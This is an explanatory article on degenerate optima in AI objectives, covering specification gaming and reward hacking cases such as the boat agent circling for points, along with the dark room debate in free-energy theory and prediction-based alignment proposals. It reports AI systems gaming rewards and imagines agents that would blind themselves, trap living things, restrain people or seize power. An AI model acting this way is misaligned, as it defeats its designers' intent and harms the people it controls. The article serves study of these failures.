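# Degenerate optima of AI objectives that minimise uncertainty or cost

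## What a degenerate optimum is and how uncertainty and cost objectives produce one

A degenerate optimum is a solution that scores best, or nearly best, on a stated goal while defeating the goal's purpose. In artificial intelligence, designers usually state the goal as a number, called the objective, and a training procedure adjusts the system to make that number as small or as large as it can. The optimum is the solution with the best value. Almost nobody would want the optima of two objectives that sound modest, minimising uncertainty and minimising cost.

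Suppose a forecaster predicts each evening whether a neighbour will go out, and is often wrong. If the forecaster locks the neighbour's door from the outside and predicts "will stay in" every night, the predictions will always be right. Similarly, managers told to bring a clinic's spending on patients as close to zero as possible will reach zero when the clinic has no patients. The forecaster and the managers both followed their instructions, but the instructions left out the reason anyone wanted forecasts or clinics.

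### Objectives and stand-ins

In *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe the wider phenomenon as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A fuller objective would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the blue block. If an objective omits any of these criteria, a degenerate solution may satisfy the rest.

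The height of a block's underside is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that leaves out some of what the designers want. Even careful designers use proxies. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their makers, points out that the real goal may come up too rarely to learn from, or may be hard to describe exactly, as a suitably polite tone is. In the dungeon game NetHack, winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Agents manage this so seldom that they learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which also goes up for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

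A crude proxy can still be harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) illustrates a test for this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The proxy can cause trouble exactly when it ranks some two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true goal. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts each as 1, no reversal is possible, because any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and any single room at most 2. If each room is really worth 1 but the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the true goal ranks them the other way round. The forecaster's objective fails in this second way, because it ranks a locked door above an open one.

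Whether a bad optimum exists also depends on what the system is able to do. A forecaster with no access to the door can't lock it, even if locking it would improve the forecaster's score. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there, on fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20 percent higher than human players. Dharna and colleagues remark that it would probably not have learned to do this if the targets had been laid out slightly differently.

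### Three ways to be less uncertain

Surprise (or surprisal) measures how unexpected an observation was. If an observer gave probability p to what then happened, the surprise is −log p. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: something the observer thought certain carries 0 bits, the result of a fair coin toss 1 bit, and a one-in-four event 2 bits. (Natural logarithms give the same quantity in units called nats.) Entropy is the average surprise over everything that might happen, with each possibility weighted by its probability:

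H = −Σ p log p

Now suppose a neighbour does one of four things each evening: cook, read, garden or go out. The observer has no idea which it will be, so they give each a probability of ¼. Each outcome carries 2 bits of surprise, so H = 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits.

The observer can bring that figure down in three ways. The first is to learn. If the neighbour keeps to a fixed rotation, such as always gardening after reading, an observer who has worked it out can predict every evening with certainty. Each evening then carries 0 bits of surprise, and the neighbour lives exactly as before. The second is to avoid the evidence. With the curtains drawn, the observer sees the same cloth every night, which is also 0 bits. The third is to control the neighbour. If a lock, a threat or a bribe leaves only one possible act, that act has probability 1, and the entropy is again 0 bits.

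These zeros measure different things:

| | Average surprise at the window | Uncertainty about what the neighbour is doing | Spread of the neighbour's evenings over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Learn the rotation | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Draw the curtains | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Restrict the neighbour to one act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An objective that specifies only "low uncertainty" leaves open whether to learn, draw the curtains or lock the door. If it measures surprise at the window, all three score equally well, and drawing the curtains takes the least work. If it measures uncertainty about what the neighbour is doing, drawing the curtains no longer helps. If it measures how much the neighbour's evenings vary, only locking the door improves the score. A designer can rule out the curtains by choosing a better measure, but locking the door gets a perfect score of zero on all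 three.

Learning is also limited if the neighbour really does choose at random, because there is then no rotation to discover and the entropy stays at 2 bits. Avoidance and control can still lower it, and control does not have to be total. If the observer nudges the neighbour into reading on 97% of evenings, with 1% left for each of the other acts, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

The same split appears in a thought experiment in *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021). An artificial agent lives outdoors among trees, weather and a wandering goat. If its objective is to minimise the entropy of its next observation, it should go where the least happens. If it minimises the entropy of its beliefs, it should find the goat, but it has no reason to prevent changes that it can foresee. If it minimises the entropy of the situations it believes itself to be in over time,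 it should find the goat and build a fence around it. The researchers preferred this last objective because they guessed that preventing change would teach an agent more complex skills. They also warned that, without safeguards, such an agent placed among living things might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperation would reduce its uncertainty more.

Avoidance doesn't even need an objective about uncertainty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) imagines an office-cleaning robot with a reward for an environment free of messes, which might disable its own vision so as to find none. (In neuroscience, avoidance is the basis of the dark room problem, the objection that a creature that minimises surprise should settle in a dark, unchanging room.)

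Control can look benign. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) concerns software that influences when office workers use energy. According to the paper, rewarding the software for low surprise is equivalent to rewarding it for reducing the day-to-day change in people's energy use. The paper counts this as an advantage because some stability is also good for the workers. That seems right for electricity, but the software would earn the same reward if the stability did them no good.

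### The same structure in a cost total

Let c₁ be what the first person costs, c₂ what the second costs, and so on. The objective is to minimise the total:

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Serving the third person more cheaply reduces their cost, c₃. Removing them from the list eliminates c₃, which saves more than any cut that still leaves them some care that costs money. The largest savings come from removing the people who cost the most, who in a clinic tend to be the most ill. The total is the same whether a missing patient recovered, moved away, was turned away or died.

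Entropy and cost objectives are especially prone to degenerate optima because neither quantity can go below zero, and each reaches zero when the world is empty in some way. Entropy is zero when only one outcome is possible, and a sum of positive costs per person is zero when there is nobody left to count. Minimising cost still works as intended if managers have no influence over who is counted, because they can then lower the total only by serving people more cheaply.

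### Constraints and penalties

Designers have two standard ways to avoid an unwanted solution. A constraint is a condition that every permitted solution must meet, regardless of the effect on the score. A penalty is an extra term in the objective that worsens the unwanted solution's score without forbidding it.

A penalty works only if it is large enough. Suppose the observer minimises average surprise plus a penalty of 1 bit for every evening on which the neighbour's door is locked. Locking the door reduces the surprise from 2 bits to 0 and adds the 1-bit penalty, for a total of 1, so the observer still locks it. With a penalty of 3 bits, the total would be 3, so the observer leaves it unlocked. A constraint against locking the door has the same effect without requiring the right number. But under either remedy, the observer can still score 0 by closing the curtains or offering a large enough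 bribe.

One could also forbid curtains and bribes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, calls listing such conditions explicitly "labor-intensive and brittle". In one of its environments, an agent has to reach a goal with a box in the way and is rewarded only for reaching it. A separate performance measure deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, because the agent can't undo either position. These deductions work because somebody foresaw what could go wrong with one box. Whether any list of conditions can be long enough in a more complex world is partly a mathematical question, and there are theorems about it.

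### An optimum that exists and an optimum that training finds

Whether an objective has a degenerate optimum depends on the objective and the environment. People easily confuse this with the separate question of whether a particular training method will reach that optimum.

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives an unusually clean demonstration. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid. The goal, worth 10 points, is eight steps away, and two pits are four steps away. Either one ends the episode. Each step before the last costs 0.1, and a discount of 0.95 per step makes later points worth less. Heading for the goal is therefore worth

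10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38

Jueng then changed the pits from a punishment to a reward of 5 points. This made a pit worth about 4.0, so reaching the goal was still optimal. But in all ten training runs the agent learned to walk into a pit, because the pit was closer and falling in ended the episode before the agent could discover anything better. With a reward above 7.774 points, falling into a pit becomes optimal, and at 20 points the agent again ended up in a pit in all ten runs.

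The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but its behaviour is a degenerate optimum only at 20 points. At 5 points, the written objective favours the goal and the learning was at fault, so better exploration would help. At 20 points, better exploration would only make the agent fall into pits more reliably. Jueng at first misread the 5-point case as a flaw in the reward, and caught the mistake by calculating the optimum exactly, which is feasible with 25 cells but not for most real systems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises a more modest step, which is to record the real measures of success separately from the training reward. This record will show that something has gone wrong, but it may not show which of the two failures it is.

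In the opposite case, the bad optimum exists but training misses it. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, trained one neural network to predict the output of another when the two receive differently altered versions of the same picture. If both networks give one identical output for every picture, each prediction is perfect but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. The full method avoided it, and a simple classifier built on the trained network correctly named the content of 72.5% of test pictures. Accuracy fell to 0.3% when the team removed the slowly updated copy that serves as the second network, and to 0.2% without an additional predictor module. Both parts were therefore needed to keep training away from the collapsed solution. Why they do so is less clear, though the team hypothesises that collapsed states are unstable under this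 kind of training.

Changing the objective can also stop collapse from scoring well. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train a system to compress each video frame into a short code and to predict the next code. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026), which adapts the method to economics, notes that "predictability alone admits a degenerate solution". A constant code is perfectly predictable but useless, so Maes and colleagues add a penalty that grows when the codes fail to spread out. For a related design, *VJEPA* (2026) has a theorem that a collapsed solution cannot be the global optimum. The theorem assumes that the network supplying the targets still gives different outputs for different inputs, so it rules out collapse in one half of the system only if the other half hasn't collapsed.

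Reward shaping, which means giving an agent small extra rewards for progress along the way, may or may not move the optimum. Under one formula, which *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) credits to work from 1999, the extra reward for a step is γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is a value that the designer assigns to each situation, s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, and γ is the discount. Extra rewards of this form speed up the search without moving the optimum, because the agent gains reward when it moves to a better situation and loses it again when it leaves. The points for targets in CoastRunners did not cancel in this way, and they moved the optimum from the finishing line to the lagoon.

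A degenerate optimum is still a risk even if training fails to find it. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution, where a poorer one would have missed it and stayed closer to what the designer meant. If so, the same objective can produce good behaviour for years and then bad behaviour after the training method is upgraded.

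## The dark room objection to surprise minimisation and its replies

The fullest debate about whether a surprise minimiser would simply find a dark room and stay there comes from neuroscience, where the surprise minimiser is a living animal. According to Karl Friston's free energy principle, an animal stays alive by keeping to the narrow range of conditions that its species can survive. A fish spends nearly all its life in water, so the sensation of lying on dry land is both improbable and dangerous for it. Friston proposes that, for any animal, staying alive amounts to avoiding improbable sensations.

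### What the free energy principle claims

Improbable according to what? The theory's answer is the animal's own model, m, which covers everything about its brain and body that amounts to an expectation about what it will sense. The surprise of a sensation s is then

−log p(s|m)

*The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017), a mathematical review, says the word "surprise" has caused much confusion because the quantity it refers to here is different from the feeling of surprise.

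An animal can't work the number out directly. To do so, as *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) explains, it would have to add up over every state of the world that could have produced the sensation. Friston therefore proposes that animals minimise a related quantity, variational free energy:

F = D_KL[q(x) ‖ p(x|s, m)] − log p(s|m)

Here x stands for the hidden causes of the sensation, and q(x) for the animal's current guess about them. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far that guess lies from the best guess the model allows. It is zero when the two agree and never negative, so F is an upper bound on surprise. F also equals the average of log q(x) − log p(x, s|m) under the animal's guess, as given in *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025). This version contains only the guess and the model, both of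 which the animal has.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle. According to its model, there is a predator nearby one time in eight, and a predator always rustles. The rest of the time there is only wind, which rustles one time in seven. A rustle then has a probability of 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/4, so its surprise is 2 bits, and wind and predator are equally likely to have caused it. If the animal is certain that it heard the wind, F is 3 bits. If it divides its belief evenly, F falls to 2 bits, and no other change in belief can lower it further. But the animal can still lower F by moving somewhere quieter, because silence has a probability of 3/4 and a surprise of only 0.4 bits.

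So perception can lower free energy to the level of surprise, and action can lower surprise itself. Perception and action have the same roles in predictive processing, the wider family of theories that includes the free energy principle, though the quantity they reduce is usually prediction error instead of free energy.

### Why an animal might never leave

If an animal can lower its surprise by going somewhere quieter, it should presumably keep going until it finds a place where nothing happens. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) describes such a place, a dark, soundproofed room with a comfortable seat, where nothing ever contradicts a prediction. People find such rooms boring within hours and unbearable within weeks, yet a creature that wanted only to minimise prediction error ought to be content to stay. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) cites an earlier, more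 favourable view of perfect prediction from the mathematician David Mumford, who in 1992 described it as the goal of the cortex and compared it to nirvana.

One reply to the dark room objection is that the creature would get hungry and leave. Sun and Firestone answer with Klein's remark that predicting hunger is different from being motivated by it. A mind in the dark room can accurately predict, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If prediction error is all that matters, starving as predicted gives it no reason to leave.

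Curiosity looks like a more promising reply, since a creature that explores now may predict better later. But exploring only helps a creature that has to live outside anyway, because one that intends to stay in the room already predicts everything it will ever sense. People also do many things that don't seem to improve their predictions even in the long run, such as dancing and riding rollercoasters. Animals do leave dark rooms, and a defender has to explain why minimising prediction error would make them leave.

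### Surprise relative to a model

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation in which Christopher Thornton speaks as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Andy Clark as a philosopher. The three do not reach agreement.

Thornton sees two options, both bad. The first is that animals have almost no model and take their probabilities from how often each raw sensation occurs. The best policy is then to block out the senses, or to move into the nearest dark room and stay there. The second is that animals may have any model at all. This avoids the dark room problem, but then "animals minimise surprise" seems to be true by definition.

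Friston takes the second option and denies that it's bad. He distinguishes H(s), how much the sensations vary, from H(s|m), how surprising they are on average to a creature with model m. A dark room minimises H(s), but only H(s|m) matters to the animal.

A made-up example shows how far the entropy of an animal's sensations, H(s), can differ from its average surprise. Suppose the animal's model gives a probability of 1/2 to being in the light and fed, 1/4 to being in the dark and fed, 3/16 to being in the light and hungry, and 1/16 to being in the dark and hungry. If it moves into a dark room for good, it will soon sense only the last of these. H(s) is then 0 because its sensations no longer vary, but each one has a surprise of 4 bits. If it instead lives outdoors in the light, fed three quarters of the time and hungry the rest, H(s) rises to about 0.8 bits, but its average surprise falls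 to about 1.35 bits, so an animal with this model should leave the dark room to reduce its surprise.

By the same reasoning, an animal that expects darkness should stay in the dark room, and Friston points out that some species have evolved to live in caves. He readily admits that this is tautological, since dark-room creatures can exist only if they can survive in dark rooms, but says the tautology is the same harmless one as in natural selection. Klein thinks the comparison fails because existing is not the same as being well adapted. An animal made sterile by a change in its surroundings, for instance, still exists but is badly adapted.

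Thornton isn't satisfied either. He imagines four robot cameras at a football ground, all built to minimise surprise, but each with its own way of assigning probabilities. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. The first robot assigns high probability to solid objects with crisp edges, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob. The second assigns high probability to blobs and does nothing. The third favours texture, and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth has a model of football, identifies the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. All four follow the same principle, and Thornton could describe any number of other robots that also follow it.

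Clark replies that the choice of model isn't really free, because only robots that behave suitably would survive and reproduce. Friston agrees and adds that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution, or a robot designer, would select it. Clark doubts this, because many species share a wood and he doesn't see how the principle could identify one of them as the best inhabitant. He also thinks somebody first has to specify the niche and the period over which to average. Friston says that minimising free energy determines both.

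The designer is a bad example for Friston's case. On Thornton's description, the second robot registers very little surprise without moving, so a designer who selected for low average surprise might well keep it, while one who wanted watchable football would reject it. Evolution does better only because a creature that ignores everything tends to die, and that fact about survival has to come from outside the surprise score. In the closing exchange of Friston and colleagues, Clark accepts that the dark room does not attract creatures like us, and that the task is now to explain how we became such creatures. He doubts that free energy explains every feature of the mind that resulted.

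### The charge of triviality

Sun and Firestone take Thornton's worry further. They grant that the reply works for dark rooms, since if I predict that I don't linger in them, lingering produces prediction error and leaving removes it. But they object that the same reasoning could explain any behaviour. It could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Either people really have these self-predictions in their heads, which Sun and Firestone find doubtful, or the account is trivially true.

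The dark room dispute has been compared with an older one in psychology. B.F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When Noam Chomsky pointed to unrewarded activities like talking to oneself, Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" then no longer explained anything.

This objection applies to the theory as an explanation of minds. The reply still works as engineering, because a robot that firmly expected daylight would leave the dark room, even if a psychologist might find that an empty explanation of why it left.

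Two groups replied in the same journal. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, say that brains make optimistic predictions. In their example, the brain keeps predicting adequate blood sugar through a famine, which drives the search for food. They argue that this is testable because, once a scientist has fixed the organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error, including how the organism will act and when it will change its mind. That seems fair as far as it goes, but the critics were asking about exactly those initial expectations.

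*Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) responds by adding a drip and a thermostat to the dark room so that it meets every bodily need, and calls the result the Homeostatic Room. A surprise minimiser should be content to stay there, yet people would probably still leave. (In the numerical example above, an animal kept permanently in the light and fed would have an average surprise of 1 bit, less than the 1.35 bits of its varied life outdoors, so relative surprise rules out the dark room but not a well-lit one.) The optimist can add further predictions about friends and hikes. But the paper argues that what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants, since an optimistic hermit would predict a day alone. If so, the theory still relies on the desires it promised to do without, but calls them optimistic predictions.

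### Why not change the prediction instead?

Self-predictions raise a second difficulty. Suppose a thirsty person predicts that they are drinking. They can remove the error by fetching water or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it is less work. The theory can therefore explain why the person fetches water only if the prediction resists revision.

Klein's objection is that people revise such predictions all the time. They stop expecting to drink when they learn that the water is contaminated, or when they are fasting. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) restate his point in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, writing that the predictions must be unrevisable to explain action but revisable to explain how people learn what is worth doing. One could add exceptions ("I drink when thirsty, unless the water is bad, or ..."), but the list would have no end. A theory that separates desires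 from predictions can explain the contaminated water case more easily, since the person just stops wanting that water.

Van de Cruys and colleagues answer by appealing to precision, the confidence that the brain attaches to a prediction. A prediction behaves like a goal when its precision is high and like a belief when it is low. In a hunger striker, a political expectation has temporarily gained more precision than the body's expectation of food. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz, and then finds that she isn't, turns a goal back into a belief. This describes how one state could play both roles, but something has to set the precision. They cite innate settings, habit and what people pick up from parents and peers, so the answer again depends partly on where an individual started.

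Pessimistic predictions are harder for defenders of surprise minimisation to explain. Someone going out for the evening may predict that they'll drink too much and so ask friends to keep watch. Sun and Firestone argue that if predictions work by fulfilling themselves, this one should make the person drink more. It would also be odd if everyone who expected a stock-market crash tried to cause one.

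Klein (2020), in the unpublished letter *Predictive Processing*, also makes a more practical complaint. He notes that the theory has no desires, drives or reward signals, only errors, and that steering by errors alone can be too slow in an emergency, such as when a lion is approaching. He gives the example of feeding a fussy toddler. If the only feedback is "no", it takes many offers to find food the toddler will accept. A richer error signal would shorten the search, but it would carry about as much information as a plain description of what the toddler wants.

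### Where the expectations come from

If innate expectations keep animals out of the dark room, a theorist has to explain those expectations. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) calls this specifying the niche, which means saying which conditions, other than the dark room, an animal acts to reach. Some deep expectations could come from experience, such as that two solid objects can't occupy the same place. But cave animals and their neighbours above ground are subject to the same physics and expect different things, so expectations peculiar to a species can't all come from regularities that every species meets. They must be innate. Sims asks why experience doesn't correct them if they are ordinary beliefs in the brain. If they are instead fixed features of the body, like metabolism, a theorist has to explain how the body feeds them into the brain's calculations.

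Sims explores the reply that evolution is also a surprise minimiser, with each generation updating the species' expectations. Cyanobacteria, for example, have no brain, but they have an internal clock that separates photosynthesis by day from nitrogen fixation by night. One can regard the clock's default rhythm as an expectation and the chemical signals that reset it as prediction error. On this view, the body's form is already part of the model. Sims admits that applying the theory this broadly may leave it without content, but suggests that it might still be useful, as idealised laws of physics are.

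Sims's reply to another objection shows this flexibility. Other critics asked whether a person who has always been poor should turn down a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be surprising. Sims replies that a deeper expectation of having food and resources would outweigh the expectation of poverty. This gives the right answer, but a theorist who treated poverty as the deeper expectation would get the wrong answer from the same principle.

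*The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) uses a simulated agent to trace the paradox mainly to the theory's inherited assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world. An agent whose model only described its surroundings would learn to expect darkness in a dark room and stay there. To leave, it must keep expecting something that isn't there. Giving up accuracy for the sake of action makes sense, but accuracy was the only standard that could have settled what the model should contain.

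### Expected free energy

Another reply does without optimism, at least at first sight. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent which plans ahead must minimise the free energy it expects in the future, and that this makes it curious. For a plan π, the usual formula for expected free energy is

G(π) = −E[log p(s|C)] − E[D_KL(q(x|s, π) ‖ q(x|π))]

where E is an average over the sensations that the agent expects if it follows the plan. The first term scores those sensations against C, the agent's preferences, which the theory writes as a probability distribution: preferred sensations have high probability and therefore a low cost. The second term is the expected information gain. It compares what the agent would believe about the hidden state of the world after sensing s with what it believed before. Because of the minus sign, a plan that promises to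 change the agent's mind gets a lower, better score.

Suppose an agent in a dark room mildly prefers the dark. It gives darkness a preferred probability of 0.4, and 0.3 to each of two things that might be outside, a meadow or a pond, which it considers equally likely. Staying has a surprise of −log₂ 0.4 = 1.32 bits and provides no information, so G is 1.32 bits. Going out has a surprise of −log₂ 0.3 = 1.74 bits, but seeing which of the two is there provides 1 bit of information, so G is only 0.74 bits and the agent goes out. Once it has seen the meadow, it has nothing more to learn there. G for a second trip would be the full 1.74 bits, so the agent returns to the dark and stays.

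The second term makes an agent explore for as long as there is something to find out. It doesn't reward noise. A screen of random static is unpredictable, but watching it gives the agent no information about anything else. Where the agent ends up depends on the first term. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives an equivalent form of G with two other terms, ambiguity (how unclearly sensations reveal their causes) and risk (how far the expected sensations diverge from the preferred ones). A dark room has no ambiguity, so in this version only risk can get the agent out, and risk depends on what the agent prefers.

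Sun and Firestone object to curiosity as a solution for two reasons. First, Seth and colleagues never say how far ahead the agent looks, whether a day or a lifetime, and a flexible horizon can fit nearly any result. Second, people replay favourite songs, from which they learn little, and take exciting trips when terminally ill. The formula rewards the trip, because G counts information whether or not there will be time to use it. But without that time, the justification that surprise now means less surprise later no longer applies. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They describe the free energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses, and say one shouldn't expect to test the principle itself directly.

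### Does curiosity follow from the principle?

Seth and colleagues insist that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics, and other proponents offer arguments for this. According to *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024), a system that minimises free energy can consistently believe only that it will continue to do so, so it should regard plans with low expected free energy as the ones it is likely to follow. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) derives an expression of the same form, expected cost minus expected information gain, for the most likely paths of a certain class of physical systems, under added constraints.

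The main reason for doubt is that a change in the agent's beliefs raises variational free energy but lowers expected free energy. Variational free energy can be written as the inaccuracy of the agent's predictions *plus* the divergence between its new beliefs and its old ones, whereas expected free energy counts that divergence with the opposite sign. Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, acknowledge that this looks paradoxical and give the usual explanation, that the agent seeks out what it can't yet predict so that it will be less surprised in the long run. That is a sensible reason for an agent to explore a world it has to live in, but it doesn't show that one formula follows from the other, and it gives no reason to explore to an agent that could stay in the dark room for good.

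*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) proves that planning by expected free energy is a case of minimising variational free energy, provided that one adds to the agent's model a prior for its preferences and "epistemic" priors of a particular form that favour informative plans. Friston's side can therefore say that no second principle is needed, but the critics seem to have the stronger argument when they reply that somebody had to choose the priors that make the agent curious.

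Having several formulas to choose from adds to the difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) uses a different one, the free energy of the expected future, which has its own information term. Seth and colleagues themselves suggest that experiments could decide which formula fits behaviour best. Researchers also sometimes separate the terms. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) makes the preferences uniform, so that they no longer affect the choice, and builds an agent whose choices depend on what it can learn about how its world works.

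### A dark room with a switch

Pazem and colleagues show that the dark room problem can easily return even when an agent uses expected free energy. Their agent lives on a three-by-three grid with food in one corner. It can smell how close the food is, on a scale from 0 to 3, but several squares smell the same, so it has to infer its position from its recent actions. It learns a map by reinforcing whatever led to correct predictions. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(ζG), where G is the action's expected free energy and the designers set ζ. Normally ζ is negative, which makes actions with low expected free energy the most likely.

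The team wanted the agent to wander around and learn the grid before it had any goal. So they gave it the most neutral-looking preference they could: it should prefer whatever its own map says is likely to happen next, averaged over its possible actions. With this substitution, G reduces to

G = D_KL[p(next state | action) ‖ p(next state)]

which is the information gained about the next state from knowing the action. An agent that minimises G will now pick the actions that tell it least. It will keep to the part of the grid where it expects the least surprise, and the researchers identify this as the dark room problem.

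They say the problem is easily solved by making ζ positive, which turns the agent from a minimiser of G into a maximiser. Suppose one move has an information gain of 0 and another has a gain of 1 nat. The agent picks the uninformative move 95% of the time with ζ = −3, 73% with ζ = −1, and 27% with ζ = +1.

Pazem and colleagues derived this dark room on paper, but the wandering agents they ran had values of ζ from 0 to 3, so none of them could settle into one. At ζ = +1, the best setting, these agents could predict about 69 steps in a row by the end of training, against 60 for agents that moved at random. At +3 they managed only 50, perhaps because they sought new information too strongly to revisit what they had learned. When the agents had a preference for the food from the start, the best setting was −3 and the worst was +3, with only 28 steps. The researchers suggest that a positive ζ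 may have made these agents avoid both exploring and reaching the food, so they had no incentive to leave the region they could already predict. That behaviour would be much like a dark room.

Agents that wandered first also seem to have learned better maps. When the team made the trained agents move at random, the middle half of the wanderers predicted 36 to 40 steps without a mistake, compared with 25 to 39 for the middle half of the food-seekers. The fix worked in a very small world, but the right sign for ζ depended on the agent's preferences, and the designers knew which sign to use because they already knew they wanted the agent to explore.

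### Expectations that do the work of preferences

Junker and colleagues argue that the debate has conflated two theories. In the older theory, optimistic predictions drive action directly. In the newer one, which uses expected free energy, the agent's beliefs about the world are separate from its preferred outcomes. They imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. It correctly learns to expect blue but still prefers red. A state that guides action and persists despite such evidence has all the functions of a desire, even if textbooks call it a prior belief. Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive processing can't explain all of human action while keeping its economical list of mental states.

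The formula for G supports them. Let r(s) be any reward that a designer might attach to each of a finite list of sensations, and set

p(s|C) = e^(r(s)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With natural logarithms, log p(s|C) is then r(s) minus a constant, so a plan that minimises the first term of G is one that maximises expected reward. Any set of rewards can be rewritten as expectations like this, including a reward for sitting in the dark.

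In a 2009 simulation that Junker and colleagues describe, Friston's team first showed an agent the correct sequence of actions, without letting it intervene, and then let it act to make its observations match. It behaved well because it had learned to expect good behaviour. Animals get suitable expectations from evolution, which has removed most of those that expected the wrong things. The designer of an artificial surprise minimiser has to supply them. This applies both to the simulated agents that have learned to hide and to proposals to make AI safe by building it to minimise prediction error, such as the philosopher William Ratoff's. The replies to the dark room objection show that such a system needn't hide, provided that its built-in expectations give it a reason to go out. Those expectations then act as its values. If a machine firmly expected the people around it to keep still, it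 would have a reason to hold them still, of the same kind that a hungry animal has to look for food.

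## Proposals to make AI safe through prediction or simplicity alone

Writing human values into an objective is hard, so some people have hoped that a simpler objective would produce good behaviour by itself. In one version, an AI that only tries to predict well would pick up morality from the people around it. In another, an AI that only looks for simple explanations would find people too interesting to harm.

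### Ratoff's argument from imitation

Ratoff (2021), in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, starts from a worry about enforcement. Even if researchers learn how to give an AI good values, a bad actor can ignore their advice. Ratoff therefore looks for a reason why a general AI would acquire good values whoever built it. His argument has four steps:

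1. Future general AI will probably have a predictive processing architecture. Developers may choose it on purpose, it may be the easiest kind to build, or it may be the only kind that can support general intelligence.
2. A system with this architecture learns how the agents around it act, comes to predict that it will act the same way, and then makes its prediction come true.
3. The agents around it are people, who mostly behave morally.
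4. It therefore comes to share their moral motivations, such as valuing humanity for its own sake and avoiding harm, regardless of the motivations it started with.

The dark room debate raises a problem for the fourth step. A useful machine, like an animal that has to leave the dark room, would need some expectations that resist evidence. Watching people behave well won't change these expectations, so part of the machine's starting motivation survives. If the machine can revise every expectation, it might well pick up its neighbours' habits, but it could also get used to an empty room. Ratoff's argument requires harmful expectations to be revisable and useful ones to be fixed, and nothing in the architecture distinguishes the two.

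The second step is also doubtful. A machine might predict people's kindness accurately but expect something different of itself, just as a dog owner can predict barking without barking. Jeffrey White, who works on robots that would develop values as humans do, notes that people champion different values, which leaves it unclear which ones a robot should end up with. Some human predictions are also bad to copy. Jan Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* describes how a person who strongly expects failure and suffering may act in ways that bring them about, because that reduces the prediction error.

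### Millidge's reply

Beren Millidge (2022), a co-author of *Curious Inferences*, accepts much of Ratoff's reasoning but thinks it describes a machine that nobody would want. As Ratoff presents it, a predictive processing agent has no particular goals and just tries to predict its data as accurately as possible. Mathematically, this is the same as making the data as probable as possible under the agent's model. If the model predicts a value μ and expects errors with a bell-shaped spread σ, the surprise of observing x is

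−log p(x) = (x − μ)² / 2σ² + constant

so the smallest squared error goes with the highest probability. Ratoff's argument would then apply to any system that imitates a record of human behaviour, whatever its architecture.

Millidge agrees that such a system would probably be safe. Suppose the record implies that, in some situation, 999 people in 1,000 would carry on with their work and one in a billion would try to seize power. Carrying on has a surprise of about 0.001 bits, and trying to seize power about 30 bits. A system that always picks the least surprising act will carry on, even if it is clever enough to see how it could take over, because more intelligence only improves its model of people.

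But people want a superintelligence to do things that humans can't, and Millidge points out that we already have plenty of average humans. He therefore rejects the idea that the first superintelligence would be of this kind.

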